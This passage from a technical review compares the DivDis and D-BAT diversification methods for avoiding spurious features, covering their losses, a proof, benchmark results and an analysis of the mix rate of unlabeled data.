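$$\min_{f_1, f_2} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_S(f_1) + L_S(f_2)\big) + \alpha\, A_U(f_1, f_2)$$

"Agree to Disagree" reports that training both models jointly was unstable and tended to produce more complex models. It shows the added complexity on a two-dimensional task where a single vertical line separates the classes, as do boundaries made of several horizontal lines. Training one model after the other gave the vertical line first and a more complex boundary second. Joint training gave two different boundaries, but neither was the vertical line. The agreement loss in the joint objective affects both models, so neither can settle on the solution that ERM would find.

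Losing that solution matters because the simplest rule may be the intended one. Sequential training always keeps the simplest rule as $f_1$. The evidence against joint training is limited to a toy example and a general report of instability, and Pagliardini and colleagues say they had some success with it.

Pagliardini and colleagues also give each model its own network. They argue that shared layers can cause trouble in a 2018 method by Saito and colleagues, which first trains shared layers and two heads on the source labels, then holds the shared layers fixed while the heads learn to disagree. If two features are completely correlated in the source data, the shared layers could discard the harder one before the disagreement begins. DivDis also shares layers, but it avoids this particular problem by training them with the disagreement loss from the start.

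### A proof for two features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that D-BAT finds the second of two features in a simple case. Each input has two binary features, $C$ and $S$, such as color and shape, and a binary label $Y$. In the source data, half of the examples have $C = S = Y = 0$ and the other half have $C = S = Y = 1$, so either feature predicts the label perfectly. The first model uses only $C$, giving label 1 a probability of 1 when $C = 1$ and 0 when $C = 0$. According to the theorem, the second model will use only $S$.

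There are four possible inputs, and the proof determines the second model's answer on each of them.

1. The second model has to match the labels on the source data, so it answers 0 when both features are 0, and 1 when both are 1.
2. The unlabeled set contains the other two inputs, $(C,S) = (1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in equal numbers. The first model answers 1 on $(1,0)$ and 0 on $(0,1)$.
3. Because the first model is certain, the average agreement loss is
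$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(-\ln p_2(0 \mid 1,0) - \ln p_2(1 \mid 0,1)\big)$$
where $p_2(0 \mid 1,0)$ is the second model's probability for label 0 when $C=1$ and $S=0$.
4. The loss is lowest, at zero, when both probabilities are 1. The second model therefore answers 0 on $(1,0)$ and 1 on $(0,1)$.

On all four inputs, the answer equals $S$.

In this proof, the two features conflict on every unlabeled input. That is the most favorable case for D-BAT, because the intended answer is always the opposite of the first model's. The theorem's statement is less clear, describing the unlabeled data as uniform over all combinations of $C$, $S$ and $Y$ that never occur in the source data. Two of these six combinations, $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, have matching features with the wrong label. If the unlabeled set included those inputs, the second model would have to agree with the first on them to fit the source data,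 and the agreement loss would be $-\ln 0$, which is infinite. The proof works only if the theorem means combinations of $C$ and $S$ alone that never occur in the source data.

Pagliardini and colleagues note that the proof depends on inputs where the features conflict. They add that D-BAT should learn varied features whenever the unlabeled set is diverse enough to contain different combinations of them. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a diverse set would normally also include inputs where the features match.

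### How the design differs from DivDis

| | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Linear heads on one shared network | Separate networks |
| Order of training | All heads together | One model after another |
| Disagreement loss | Mutual information | Agreement loss |
| Where the loss is defined | On a whole batch | On each input |
| Pair with the worst score | Identical or exactly opposite answers | Identical answers |

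D-BAT's loss is a sum over individual inputs, so it works with batches of any size, and splitting a batch to save memory does not change the gradient. D-BAT also needs no prior on label frequencies. A second model that always predicted "cow" would agree with the first on every input the first classifies as a cow, and the agreement loss already penalizes that. However, D-BAT requires a full network for each additional model, while DivDis adds only a small head.

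Benoit and colleagues built a sequential version of DivDis, called DivDis-Seq, to compare its loss with D-BAT's without also changing the order of training.

Pagliardini and colleagues call mutual information "theoretically the wrong measure" of diversity and support this with an experiment based on Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional task. They fix a first classifier that separates top from bottom and compare the other linear classifiers that fit the labels. Maximizing disagreement with the first classifier selects the intended left-right classifier, whereas minimizing mutual information selects a diagonal one.

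However, their unlabeled points fill only the two quadrants where the top-bottom and left-right rules give opposite answers, so the mutual information penalty is at its largest. In the original task, the unlabeled points cover all four quadrants and the two rules are independent. The experiment shows that mutual information can favor the wrong classifier on one kind of unlabeled set, but not that it does so on the original task. D-BAT's result also depends on the unlabeled set. Benoit and colleagues prove that on this task its second model is the intended classifier when the rules conflict on every unlabeled point, and moves away from it as the share of such points falls.

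## How well do DivDis and D-BAT score on Waterbirds, CelebA and other benchmarks?

The scores in the two original papers are hard to compare because Lee and colleagues mostly report worst-group accuracy for DivDis, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues report D-BAT's accuracy over the whole test set. The two teams also used different amounts of labeled data to choose which head or model to keep. In most of the DivDis experiments, Lee and colleagues trained two heads and kept the one that did better on 16 labeled target images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained two models and kept the one with the higher accuracy on a labeled validation set, which has 1,199 images for Waterbirds.

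### DivDis on completely correlated data

The -CC source data contain only the majority groups, while the unlabeled validation images and the test data include all groups. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT), all trained on the same source data. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group. JTT trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

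The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 33% on MultiNLI-CC, which has three labels, and 50% on every other task.

| Task (label, with spurious attribute) | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird, background) | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC-1 (open mouth, lipstick) | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC-2 (attractive, smiling) | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
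| CelebA-CC-3 (wavy hair, high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 34.0 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC-4 (heavy makeup, big lips) | 23.0 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC (contradiction, negation words) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis beat Group DRO by 35 points and ERM by 75. The ERM score looks low, though, because a plain ensemble of two networks in the same paper reached 34.8%, and averaging two similar networks should not add 28 points. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, also removed the minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, and got 33.4% with ERM and 27.6% with Group DRO. DivDis still beats both the 34.8% and the 33.4% baselines by a little under 50 points.

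On CelebA-CC-3, DivDis scored 67.1%, below both ERM (71.9%) and Group DRO (83.7%). Its average accuracy was also the lowest of the three, at 80.6%, compared with 87.0% for ERM and 88.2% for Group DRO. ERM's fairly good score suggests that wavy hair was easier to learn than high cheekbones, so ordinary training already favored the intended rule. Training the heads to be independent could then do harm. If wavy hair and high cheekbones tend to occur together in the unlabeled photographs, two heads that each used one attribute would not be independent, and DivDis could lower its loss by moving them away from those rules.

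Two tables in the DivDis paper give different JTT scores for CelebA-CC-1, 51.2% in one and 26.5% in the other. The second table probably has a copying error, because its JTT scores for CelebA-CC-1 and CelebA-CC-2 are identical to the first table's scores for Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC-1. The values above for these tasks come from the first table. Only the second table covers CelebA-CC-3 and CelebA-CC-4, so their JTT scores are less certain.

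On MultiNLI-CC, JTT, Group DRO and DivDis all had average accuracies between 79% and 80%, but DivDis was about 31 points better on the worst group.

Lee and colleagues also used two kinds of artificial image in which they controlled every feature. The first kind, which Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, showed a digit above a car or truck, and the classifier was meant to rely on the vehicle. Digit and vehicle were completely correlated in the source data but paired at random in the unlabeled set. DivDis averaged over 75% accuracy on the target distribution, while ERM, JTT and Group DRO did no better than chance. When Lee and colleagues weakened the correlation in the source data, the other methods caught up with DivDis.

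In the second kind, each image was a collage of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and an object from the CIFAR photographs. Any of the four could predict the source label. With four heads, the best head for each feature scored as follows, in percent:

| Feature | Best DivDis head | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| House number | 75.1 | 89.7 |
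| Clothing | 66.1 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR object | 53.4 | 68.7 |

Random guessing would score 50%, so no head learned much about the CIFAR objects. The scores are also biased upward, because Lee and colleagues picked the best head for each feature after testing all of them.

### DivDis on medical images

The chest X-ray experiment uses the dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain. Lee and colleagues trained two heads, using an unlabeled set of validation images, half of which showed a drain. Building this set requires knowing which images show drains, so it still requires some annotation.

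The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. For patients without a drain, DivDis reached an AUC of 0.737, against 0.717 for ERM and 0.721 for pseudo-labeling, which trains a network on its own predictions for the unlabeled images. For patients with a drain, DivDis scored 0.902 and the other two methods scored 0.904. One would expect this pattern from a head that relies less on the drain, but the difference is small.

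Overall accuracy improved more, from 88.3% with ERM to 93.4%, although overall AUC barely changed (0.828 to 0.836). Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on where the cutoff between "healthy" and "diseased" lies, so most of the accuracy gain may come from a better cutoff rather than better recognition of the disease.

Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to detect tumors at a hospital that contributed no training data. The source data contain 455,954 labeled images, and Lee and colleagues used 600,030 unlabeled ones. DivDis reached 90.4% average accuracy. They compared this with published scores for other methods that use unlabeled target data:

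| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7 |
| DANN | 68.4 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 |
| CORAL | 77.9 |
| NoisyStudent | 86.7 |
| DivDis | 90.4 |

DANN and CORAL try to make features similar across hospitals, while pseudo-labeling, FixMatch and NoisyStudent train on predicted labels. All of these methods except NoisyStudent score below the 80.3% that Pagliardini and colleagues report for plain ERM on Camelyon17, so NoisyStudent is the only strong competitor in the table. DivDis beats it by 3.7 points, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.7.

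### DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA

The original benchmarks contain examples that break the spurious correlation, and JTT and Group DRO can use them. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with published JTT scores under two ways of choosing the training settings: by the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels, and by the highest average validation accuracy, which doesn't.

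| Method and tuning | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, tuned with group labels | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DivDis, tuned with group labels | 85.6 | 55.0 |
| JTT, tuned on average accuracy | 62.5 | 40.6 |
| DivDis, tuned on average accuracy | 81.0 | 55.0 |

With group labels for tuning, DivDis scores about the same as JTT on Waterbirds and 26 points lower on CelebA. Without group labels, it scores higher than JTT on both. The comparison somewhat favors DivDis because it also used unlabeled target images and 16 target labels to choose the head.

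The poor CelebA score makes sense because DivDis looks for different rules that all fit the source data, and "women are blond, men are not" doesn't fit that data. Using the official validation set as the unlabeled data would not help much either, since blond men make up 0.9% of it, the same as in the training set.

### D-BAT

Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on three datasets with a complete correlation and three natural ones. For the scores in the table, the unlabeled images came from the test distribution. Each score is the average accuracy, in percent, of the better of two models.

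| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits (shape, with color) | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digit above clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 |

In the first dataset, every digit has its own color in the source data (every 1 is pink, for instance). The test images have random colors and are labeled by shape. ERM scores near 10%, which is chance for ten digits, so it learns almost nothing about shape. The other two synthetic datasets place a zero or a one above an item of clothing or a vehicle, and the lower picture determines the test label. On these, too, ERM is close to chance, while D-BAT finds the second feature.

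Office-Home contains photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of everyday object. The researchers trained on product images and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs. D-BAT's gain of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs. No single spurious rule is known for this dataset, so it isn't clear what the second model should learn that the first does not.

On Waterbirds, D-BAT used the ordinary training set, with its 240 exceptions, and the validation images as the unlabeled set. Its 88.7% accuracy is an average over all test images, so it can't be compared with DivDis's worst-group accuracy of 85.6%. According to *SAGE* (2026), the test set has 5,794 images, of which 642 show waterbirds on land. A model with 88.7% accuracy makes about 655 errors, so in principle it could get every waterbird on land wrong.

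D-BAT's gain of 2.7 points in average accuracy on Waterbirds is weak evidence about its reliance on backgrounds, because a network can have a high average and still do poorly on the worst group. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) later trained an ERM network that averaged 85.8%, almost the same as the ERM model in the D-BAT paper, but its worst-group accuracy was only 57.3%. Averages also vary a lot with the details of training. ERM networks trained by Roder and Schweighofer averaged 93.6%, well above D-BAT's score, but still got only 74.9% on the worst group.

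The 12.8-point gain on Camelyon17 is much larger, but the disagreement loss may not fully explain it. Pagliardini and colleagues gave that loss a weight of $\alpha = 10^{-6}$. At this weight, an unlabeled image on which the second model confidently agrees with the first affects the second model's output scores about a millionth as strongly as a source image that it gets confidently wrong. The disagreement loss gains relative influence later in training, as the source loss shrinks.

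The unlabeled images could also have helped through batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals according to the images in each training batch. The network here is a ResNet-50, which normally uses it. If the unlabeled images passed through the network in training mode, batch normalization could have adapted the network to the test hospital's images without any disagreement. A control run with the same unlabeled batches and $\alpha = 0$ would show how much of the gain came from this.

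### Which comparisons are fair?

Lee and colleagues call their comparison with ERM, JTT and Group DRO on the -CC datasets naive, and they expected those methods to fail. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis could use 1,199 images from the target distribution, half of which broke the correlation between bird type and background. The other methods had only source images, all of which followed it.

When no training examples break the spurious correlation, JTT and Group DRO also lose the information they depend on. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that JTT cannot produce a different second model if the first classifies every training example correctly. Group DRO has only one group left in each class, so it can only balance waterbirds against landbirds. Their low scores show that the source labels were not enough, but not that disagreement is the best way to use unlabeled images.

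A comparison is fairer when every method gets some information about the target distribution. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, Lee and colleagues added labeled target images to ERM's training set. They also used such images for Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which keeps an ERM network's features and retrains its last layer on equal numbers of images from each group. DivDis with four target labels did better than either method with 128. The medical experiments are also fairer, because the competing methods had unlabeled images too. In those experiments, DivDis's lead over the best competing method was much smaller than its lead over ERM on Waterbirds-CC.

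The two original papers offer only two reasonably close comparisons between DivDis and D-BAT. One is on Camelyon17, where Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with the benchmark's unlabeled validation images, which come from a different hospital than the test images, and it scored 90.4%. D-BAT scored 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with validation images, so the 88.8% is the closer comparison. The 1.6-point difference is about one standard deviation for either method.

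In the other comparison, both papers used images of a digit (zero or one) above a vehicle (car or truck), with digits and vehicles paired at random in the unlabeled set. DivDis scored over 75% and D-BAT 73.3%. The two methods score about the same in both comparisons, although the researchers used different amounts of label information to choose the head.

### Reruns by other researchers

Benoit and colleagues reran both methods on Waterbirds-CC with the published code and a range of pretrained networks. They assumed an oracle that picks the better of the two heads, so their scores are the highest a user could get from them. With the second-best network for each method, worst-group accuracy was 57.1% for D-BAT and 49.4% for DivDis. The DivDis score had a standard deviation of 10.3 points over three runs.

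They describe the gap between the best and second-best networks as 10 to 20 points, so the best networks would reach at most about 77% with D-BAT and 69% with DivDis, below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis. The rerun still supports the claim that training networks to disagree can produce one that classifies by the bird, even when bird and background are completely correlated, but the original score seems to depend on a favorable setup.

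The ordinary Waterbirds result has held up better. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) reports a four-head DivDis run that again used the validation images as the unlabeled set. The best head reached 87.2% worst-group accuracy, slightly above the original 85.6%. Combining all four heads gave only 78.3%, so a user who couldn't identify the best head would have lost about nine points.

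### Other methods in 2026

Newer papers mostly use the ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA benchmarks. *ProME* (2026) sorts competing methods by their access to group labels, which also helps compare DivDis with them. Group DRO has the most access, with group labels for both training and validation images. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists it at 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, while *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) gives 90.6% and 89.3%. DFR needs group labels only for validation images, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) cites earlier scores for it of 92.9% and 88.3%.

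Other recent methods use no group labels. Kumar blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained ERM network changes its prediction. Predictions usually stay the same for images that follow the background rule, but the network has often memorized the exceptions by fine details that blurring destroys. The test flagged about 70% of the exceptions, along with 293 ordinary images. Giving the flagged images more weight in a second round of training raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels. These results come from a single run on one dataset.

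Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, also search for informative training images without using group labels. They trained an ERM model on a selected 10% of Waterbirds and report a gain of 11.33 points in worst-group accuracy. The method in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* corrects for bias only at prediction time and leaves the trained network unchanged.

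| Method | Information besides source labels | Waterbirds, worst group (%) | CelebA, worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | Group labels on validation images | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Group DRO | Group labels on training and validation images | 90.6 to 91.4 | 88.9 to 89.3 |
| JTT | Group labels on validation images, for tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| DivDis | Unlabeled target images, 16 target labels, group labels for tuning | 85.6 | 55.0 |
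| Kumar | None | 80.8 | not tested |
| *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* | None | 63.8 | 53.8 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the scores come from different training setups. On ordinary Waterbirds alone, recent ERM scores range from 45.9% to 74.9%. But on CelebA, DivDis trails JTT by 26 points and DFR and Group DRO by more than 30, gaps too large to dismiss. It scores about the same there as a method that uses no extra information and doesn't retrain the network.

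DivDis has a clearer advantage when the training data contains no exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer trained several methods on Waterbirds with and without the minority groups. Removing those groups lowered Group DRO's score from 82.2% to 27.6% and DFR's from 90.7% to 15.1%. Kumar's approach works by detecting exceptions, so it would have none to detect in such data.

However, a method that used patch labels instead of unlabeled target images did better than DivDis in nearly the same setting. Roder and Schweighofer marked which patches showed the bird in 287 training images and used these labels to train a second network to separate birds from backgrounds. They then filled in the backgrounds and pasted birds onto them at random, which broke the correlation between bird and background in the training data. Worst-group accuracy reached about 92% when training without the minority groups, roughly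 ten points above DivDis's published score on Waterbirds-CC.

This approach works only if the designer knows beforehand that the background is the problem and can separate it from the object. With DivDis, the designer can train the heads first and find out afterwards which one relies on the background. DivDis also applies to features that can't be cut out and pasted elsewhere, such as the smile in CelebA-CC-2. Its lead over Group DRO on that task was only seven points, however.

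## What must the unlabeled data contain?

Two heads can learn different rules only if the unlabeled set contains inputs on which those rules give different answers. Suppose the unlabeled set, like the labeled set, contained only cows on grass and camels on sand. The animal rule and the background rule would agree on every image, and neither DivDis nor D-BAT could reward a head for using one instead of the other.

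Cows on sand and camels on grass are *conflict inputs*, on which the two rules differ. Cows on grass and camels on sand are *matching inputs*. The *mix rate*, $m$, is the share of conflict inputs in the unlabeled set. If the intended rule is always right, the mix rate is also the spurious rule's error rate on that set.

Benoit and colleagues instead use the spurious ratio, the share of inputs on which the two rules agree, so a spurious ratio of 0.25 is a mix rate of 0.75. Lee and colleagues also use a "mix ratio", but it describes the labeled data. It ranges from 0, when the correlation is complete, to 1, when the source data follow the target distribution.

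The experiments with a known spurious rule cover only a few mix rates:

| Experiment | Unlabeled inputs | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|
| DivDis, two-dimensional task | Points spread evenly over all four quadrants | 0.5 |
| DivDis, digit above vehicle | Digits and vehicles paired at random | 0.5 |
| DivDis and D-BAT, Waterbirds | Validation images | 0.5 |
| D-BAT, digit above clothing or vehicle | Digits and lower pictures paired at random | 0.5 |
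| D-BAT, colored digits | Ten digits in random colors | about 0.9 |
| D-BAT, proof for two features | Conflict inputs only | 1 |
| D-BAT, test of mutual information | Points in the two conflict quadrants | 1 |

The figure for colored digits assumes that the random colors are the ten from the source data, so one digit in ten gets its usual color by chance. Camelyon17 and Office-Home have no entry because nobody has identified a single spurious rule in them.

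### What each loss rewards

Suppose the labels are balanced and both rules answer "cow" half the time. At a mix rate of $m$, the pairs (cow, cow) and (camel, camel) each have probability $(1-m)/2$, and the two mixed pairs each have probability $m/2$. The mutual information between the intended and spurious rules is then

$$I(m) = \ln 2 + m \ln m + (1-m)\ln(1-m)$$

D-BAT's agreement loss is infinite if two fully confident heads agree on even one input, so a comparison needs less confident predictions. If each head gives its chosen answer a probability of 90%, the loss is 1.71 on a matching input and 0.20 on a conflict input. The average loss over the unlabeled set is then about $1.71 - 1.52\,m$, where $m$ is the fraction of conflict inputs.

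| Mix rate | Mutual information | Agreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 1.64 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

The mutual information that DivDis minimizes is lowest when the two rules disagree on half the inputs. It rises equally on either side of that point, because it penalizes opposite answers as much as identical ones. D-BAT's loss keeps falling until the two rules disagree on every input.

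The table compares different unlabeled sets, but in training the set is fixed and only the heads change. Minimizing a loss leads to the intended rule if no other second head has a lower loss on the same data.

### Is mutual information the wrong measure?

Pagliardini and colleagues based their objection to mutual information on a version of the two-dimensional task with a mix rate of 1, whereas the original has 0.5. The same task can show at what mix rates the objection holds. The source points fill the upper left and lower right quadrants, which makes the other two the conflict quadrants. Let the first head separate top from bottom, which is the spurious rule. Let the second be any straight boundary through the center that fits the source labels. Such a boundary has to pass through the conflict quadrants. If the second head gives the intended answer on a share $g$ of the conflict points,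 it differs from the first head on a share $mg$ of all unlabeled points. Both heads give each label half the time, so they are independent when they differ on half the points:

$$mg = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{2m}$$

At a mix rate of 1, $g$ is one half. The boundary cuts the conflict quadrants along the diagonal, which is the wrong classifier that Pagliardini and colleagues found. As the mix rate falls, the boundary turns toward the intended one:

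| Mix rate | Tilt away from the intended boundary | Conflict points classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45° | 50% |
| 0.75 | 34° | 67% |
| 0.6 | 18° | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0° | 100% |

These angles match the formula that Benoit and colleagues derive in the proof of their Proposition 1 for DivDis-Seq, their sequential version of DivDis. They consider mix rates from 0.5 to 1 and conclude that DivDis-Seq finds the intended rule only at 0.5. Below 0.5, no boundary that fits the labels can differ from the first head on half the points. The intended boundary comes closest to half, so it still has the lowest mutual information.

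Mutual information is therefore the wrong measure on this task when the mix rate is above 0.5, but it is suitable at 0.5 or below if the second head has to fit the labels. A mix rate above 0.5 means the spurious rule does worse than a coin flip on the unlabeled set. Someone who deliberately collected cows on sand and camels on grass could produce such a set. Pairing animals and backgrounds at random gives a rate of 0.5, and the rate falls below that if some of the correlation survives in the target distribution.

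Benoit and colleagues have no proof for ordinary DivDis, because the two heads influence each other during training. In their experiments on the same task, DivDis learned both rules at a mix rate of 0.5, but neither head learned the intended rule at a mix rate of 1.

### Does D-BAT need conflict on every input?

Proposition 1 also covers D-BAT. Under the proposition, D-BAT's second model is the intended left-right rule at a mix rate of 1 and the exact opposite of the top-bottom rule at 0.5. The top-bottom rule fits every source label, so its opposite gets them all wrong, even though fitting those labels is half of D-BAT's objective.

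The proof of this result assumes that both models give every answer a probability of 0 or 1. The agreement loss is then infinite if the second model agrees with the first on any matching point. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the second model must reverse all of the first model's answers, whatever the source loss. But under the same assumption, the source loss is infinite if the model mislabels any source point. At a mix rate of 0.5, every boundary either agrees with the first model on some matching points or mislabels some source points. The total loss is therefore infinite for every boundary, and the proof gives no reason to prefer the opposite rule.

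The proposition also states that D-BAT's boundary rotates gradually as the mix rate falls from 1 to 0.5. In the proof, however, D-BAT jumps to the opposite rule as soon as matching points appear. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge this and say the boundary rotates in practice because the unlabeled set contains only a sample of the matching points.

The answer is different under D-BAT's original constraint, which requires the second model to fit the source labels. The second model can then disagree with the first only on conflict inputs, and it disagrees most by giving the intended answer on all of them. The best second model is therefore the intended rule at every mix rate above zero.

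In practice D-BAT replaces the constraint with a penalty of weight $\alpha$, so the outcome depends on $\alpha$. Suppose the second model gives the intended answer on every conflict point but mislabels a share $s$ of the points in the matching quadrants. If simple error rates replace the logarithmic losses, the source loss is $s$, the models agree on a share $(1-m)(1-s)$ of the unlabeled points, and the total is

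$$s + \alpha(1-m)(1-s)$$

The total is lowest at $s = 0$, the intended rule, when $\alpha(1-m)$ is below 1. When it is above 1, the opposite rule has the lowest total. At a mix rate of 0.5, the switch happens at $\alpha = 2$.

The logarithmic losses give the same threshold for a network flexible enough to set its output on matching inputs freely. The total loss is lowest when the network gives the correct label on those inputs a probability of $1/(1+\alpha(1-m))$. At a mix rate of 0.5, this is 67% with $\alpha = 1$ and 29% with $\alpha = 5$.

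Pagliardini and colleagues used weights $\alpha$ between one millionth and 1, all below the threshold. Benoit and colleagues used a weight of 5 in their main image experiments. At that weight, mislabeling matching inputs lowers the total loss whenever the mix rate is below 0.8. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite rule appears in practice only if $\alpha$ is large enough. When they repeated the two-dimensional task with a small neural network, D-BAT's second model mislabeled training points at mix rates of 0.75 and 0.5.

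Below a mix rate of 1, a smaller $\alpha$ can therefore keep D-BAT's disagreement term from overriding the labels. But a smaller weight doesn't help DivDis-Seq above a mix rate of 0.5, because the tilted boundary already fits every label and has zero mutual information with the first head.

### The sweeps on images

Benoit and colleagues tested whether real images show the same pattern. They used the images of a digit above a car or truck, with digit and vehicle completely correlated in the source data, and varied how often the two conflicted in the unlabeled set. They tested on images with random pairings and reported the better head's results.

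D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 1, while DivDis and DivDis-Seq did best at 0.5. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from these values. Both methods fell to chance as the mix rate approached zero. This is unavoidable, because the unlabeled images then contain no sign that digit and vehicle are different features. The trend was similar for images of a digit above a coat or dress.

The large weight cannot explain all of D-BAT's losses. Benoit and colleagues also chose the best $\alpha$ separately for each mix rate, using labeled validation images with random pairings, and D-BAT still did best at a mix rate of 1. A weight small enough for the network to keep fitting the source labels also does little to make it learn the vehicle, which is much harder to learn than the digit. The calculation with free outputs doesn't account for this difficulty. Training more heads didn't remove the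 pattern either.

Even so, D-BAT can work well at a mix rate of 0.5. In the original paper, it scored highest on the digit and clothing images, which had that mix rate.

Benoit and colleagues also made a version of CelebA with a complete correlation between hair color and gender. They call it CelebA-CC, although it differs from the four tasks of that name in the DivDis paper. The table gives average test accuracy in percent:

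| Mix rate | D-BAT | DivDis-Seq |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| 0 | 74.6 | 73.2 |

For these photographs, having some conflict inputs matters far more than having the ideal share. Without any, both methods score at least 10 points below their best. Each method does best at its predicted mix rate, but D-BAT scores only 1.8 points lower at 0.5 than at 1, and DivDis-Seq only 1.3 points lower at 1 than at 0.5. At a mix rate of 1, where D-BAT should have the advantage, the two scores are practically equal.

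Average accuracy is also a poor measure for this task. On the official CelebA test set, a classifier that always predicted "not blond" would score 86.7%, more than any score in the table. Unless the researchers balanced the test groups, the scores barely reflect accuracy on blond men, the group where the spurious rule does the most harm.

Daniels and colleagues have since varied the mix rate when testing their method, ACE. The best unlabeled set also depends on the network's architecture, because different networks may learn different spurious rules first.

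### When the mix rate is not enough

The ideal mix rate of 0.5 for DivDis assumes balanced predictions. Suppose instead that 10% of patients have a disease and 10% show a spurious sign of it. If the two are independent, 9% of patients have only the disease and 9% have only the sign, so the two differ for 18% of patients. Even if no patient has both, they differ for only 20%, so a mix rate of 0.5 is impossible. The target for DivDis is the mix rate at which the two rules are independent, which depends on how common the disease and the sign are.

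The problem does not arise in Waterbirds, even though only 22% of its validation images show waterbirds. Half of the birds in each class have a water background, so bird and background are independent and the mix rate is 0.5.

Two unlabeled sets with the same mix rate can also contain different kinds of conflict. Suppose the unlabeled photographs include cows on sand but no camels on grass. On these photographs, the animal rule gives the same answers as a rule that predicts "cow" if either the animal or the background indicates one, so any loss calculated from the predictions is the same for both rules. A head that learned the combined rule would classify every unlabeled photograph correctly but call a camel on grass a cow. The Waterbirds validation set contains both kinds of conflict.

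Each spurious rule has its own mix rate. If all the cows were photographed in daylight and all the camels at dusk, the light would predict the labels too. An unlabeled set that mixed the backgrounds but kept this pattern would have a mix rate of 0.5 for the background and zero for the light. The heads could separate the animal from the background but not from the light, even with more photographs of the same kind.

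A related result holds for methods that learn from several labeled datasets, called environments, such as images from different hospitals. These methods look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much the average values of the spurious features differ between environments. If these averages don't differ, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features.

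In one version of their model, the number of examples needed is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number. They also show that a large shift in one spurious feature can leave others almost unchanged, and that a few varied environments can be more informative than many similar ones. Their statistical results assume labeled environments and a linear model with normally distributed data, so the numbers don't carry over to DivDis or D-BAT. But both kinds of method need data in which each spurious feature varies separately from the intended one.

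### Unlabeled data unlike the test data

So far, the unlabeled images have contained the same kinds of object as the test images. Pagliardini and colleagues also trained D-BAT with unlabeled images from a different distribution than the test images. For the vehicle task, they put zeros and ones above frogs, cats and other objects, but no cars or trucks. For the clothing task, they used garments other than coats and dresses. For Office-Home, they used artworks and tested on ordinary photographs, and for Camelyon17, they used tissue images from a different hospital than the test images.

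The table gives the accuracy of the better of two models, in percent. The two ERM figures for Office-Home come from separate sets of runs.

| Dataset | ERM | D-BAT, unlabeled data like the test data | D-BAT, unlabeled data from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit above vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Office-Home | 50.4 and 51.7 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

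D-BAT kept 86% of its gain over ERM on the clothing task and 66% on Camelyon17, but only 34% on the vehicle task. On Office-Home, with artworks as the unlabeled images, it did exactly as well as ERM. It scored about 90% on colored digits with either kind of unlabeled data, but the two results aren't comparable because the classifier had to distinguish only five digits instead of ten when the unlabeled digits were unfamiliar.

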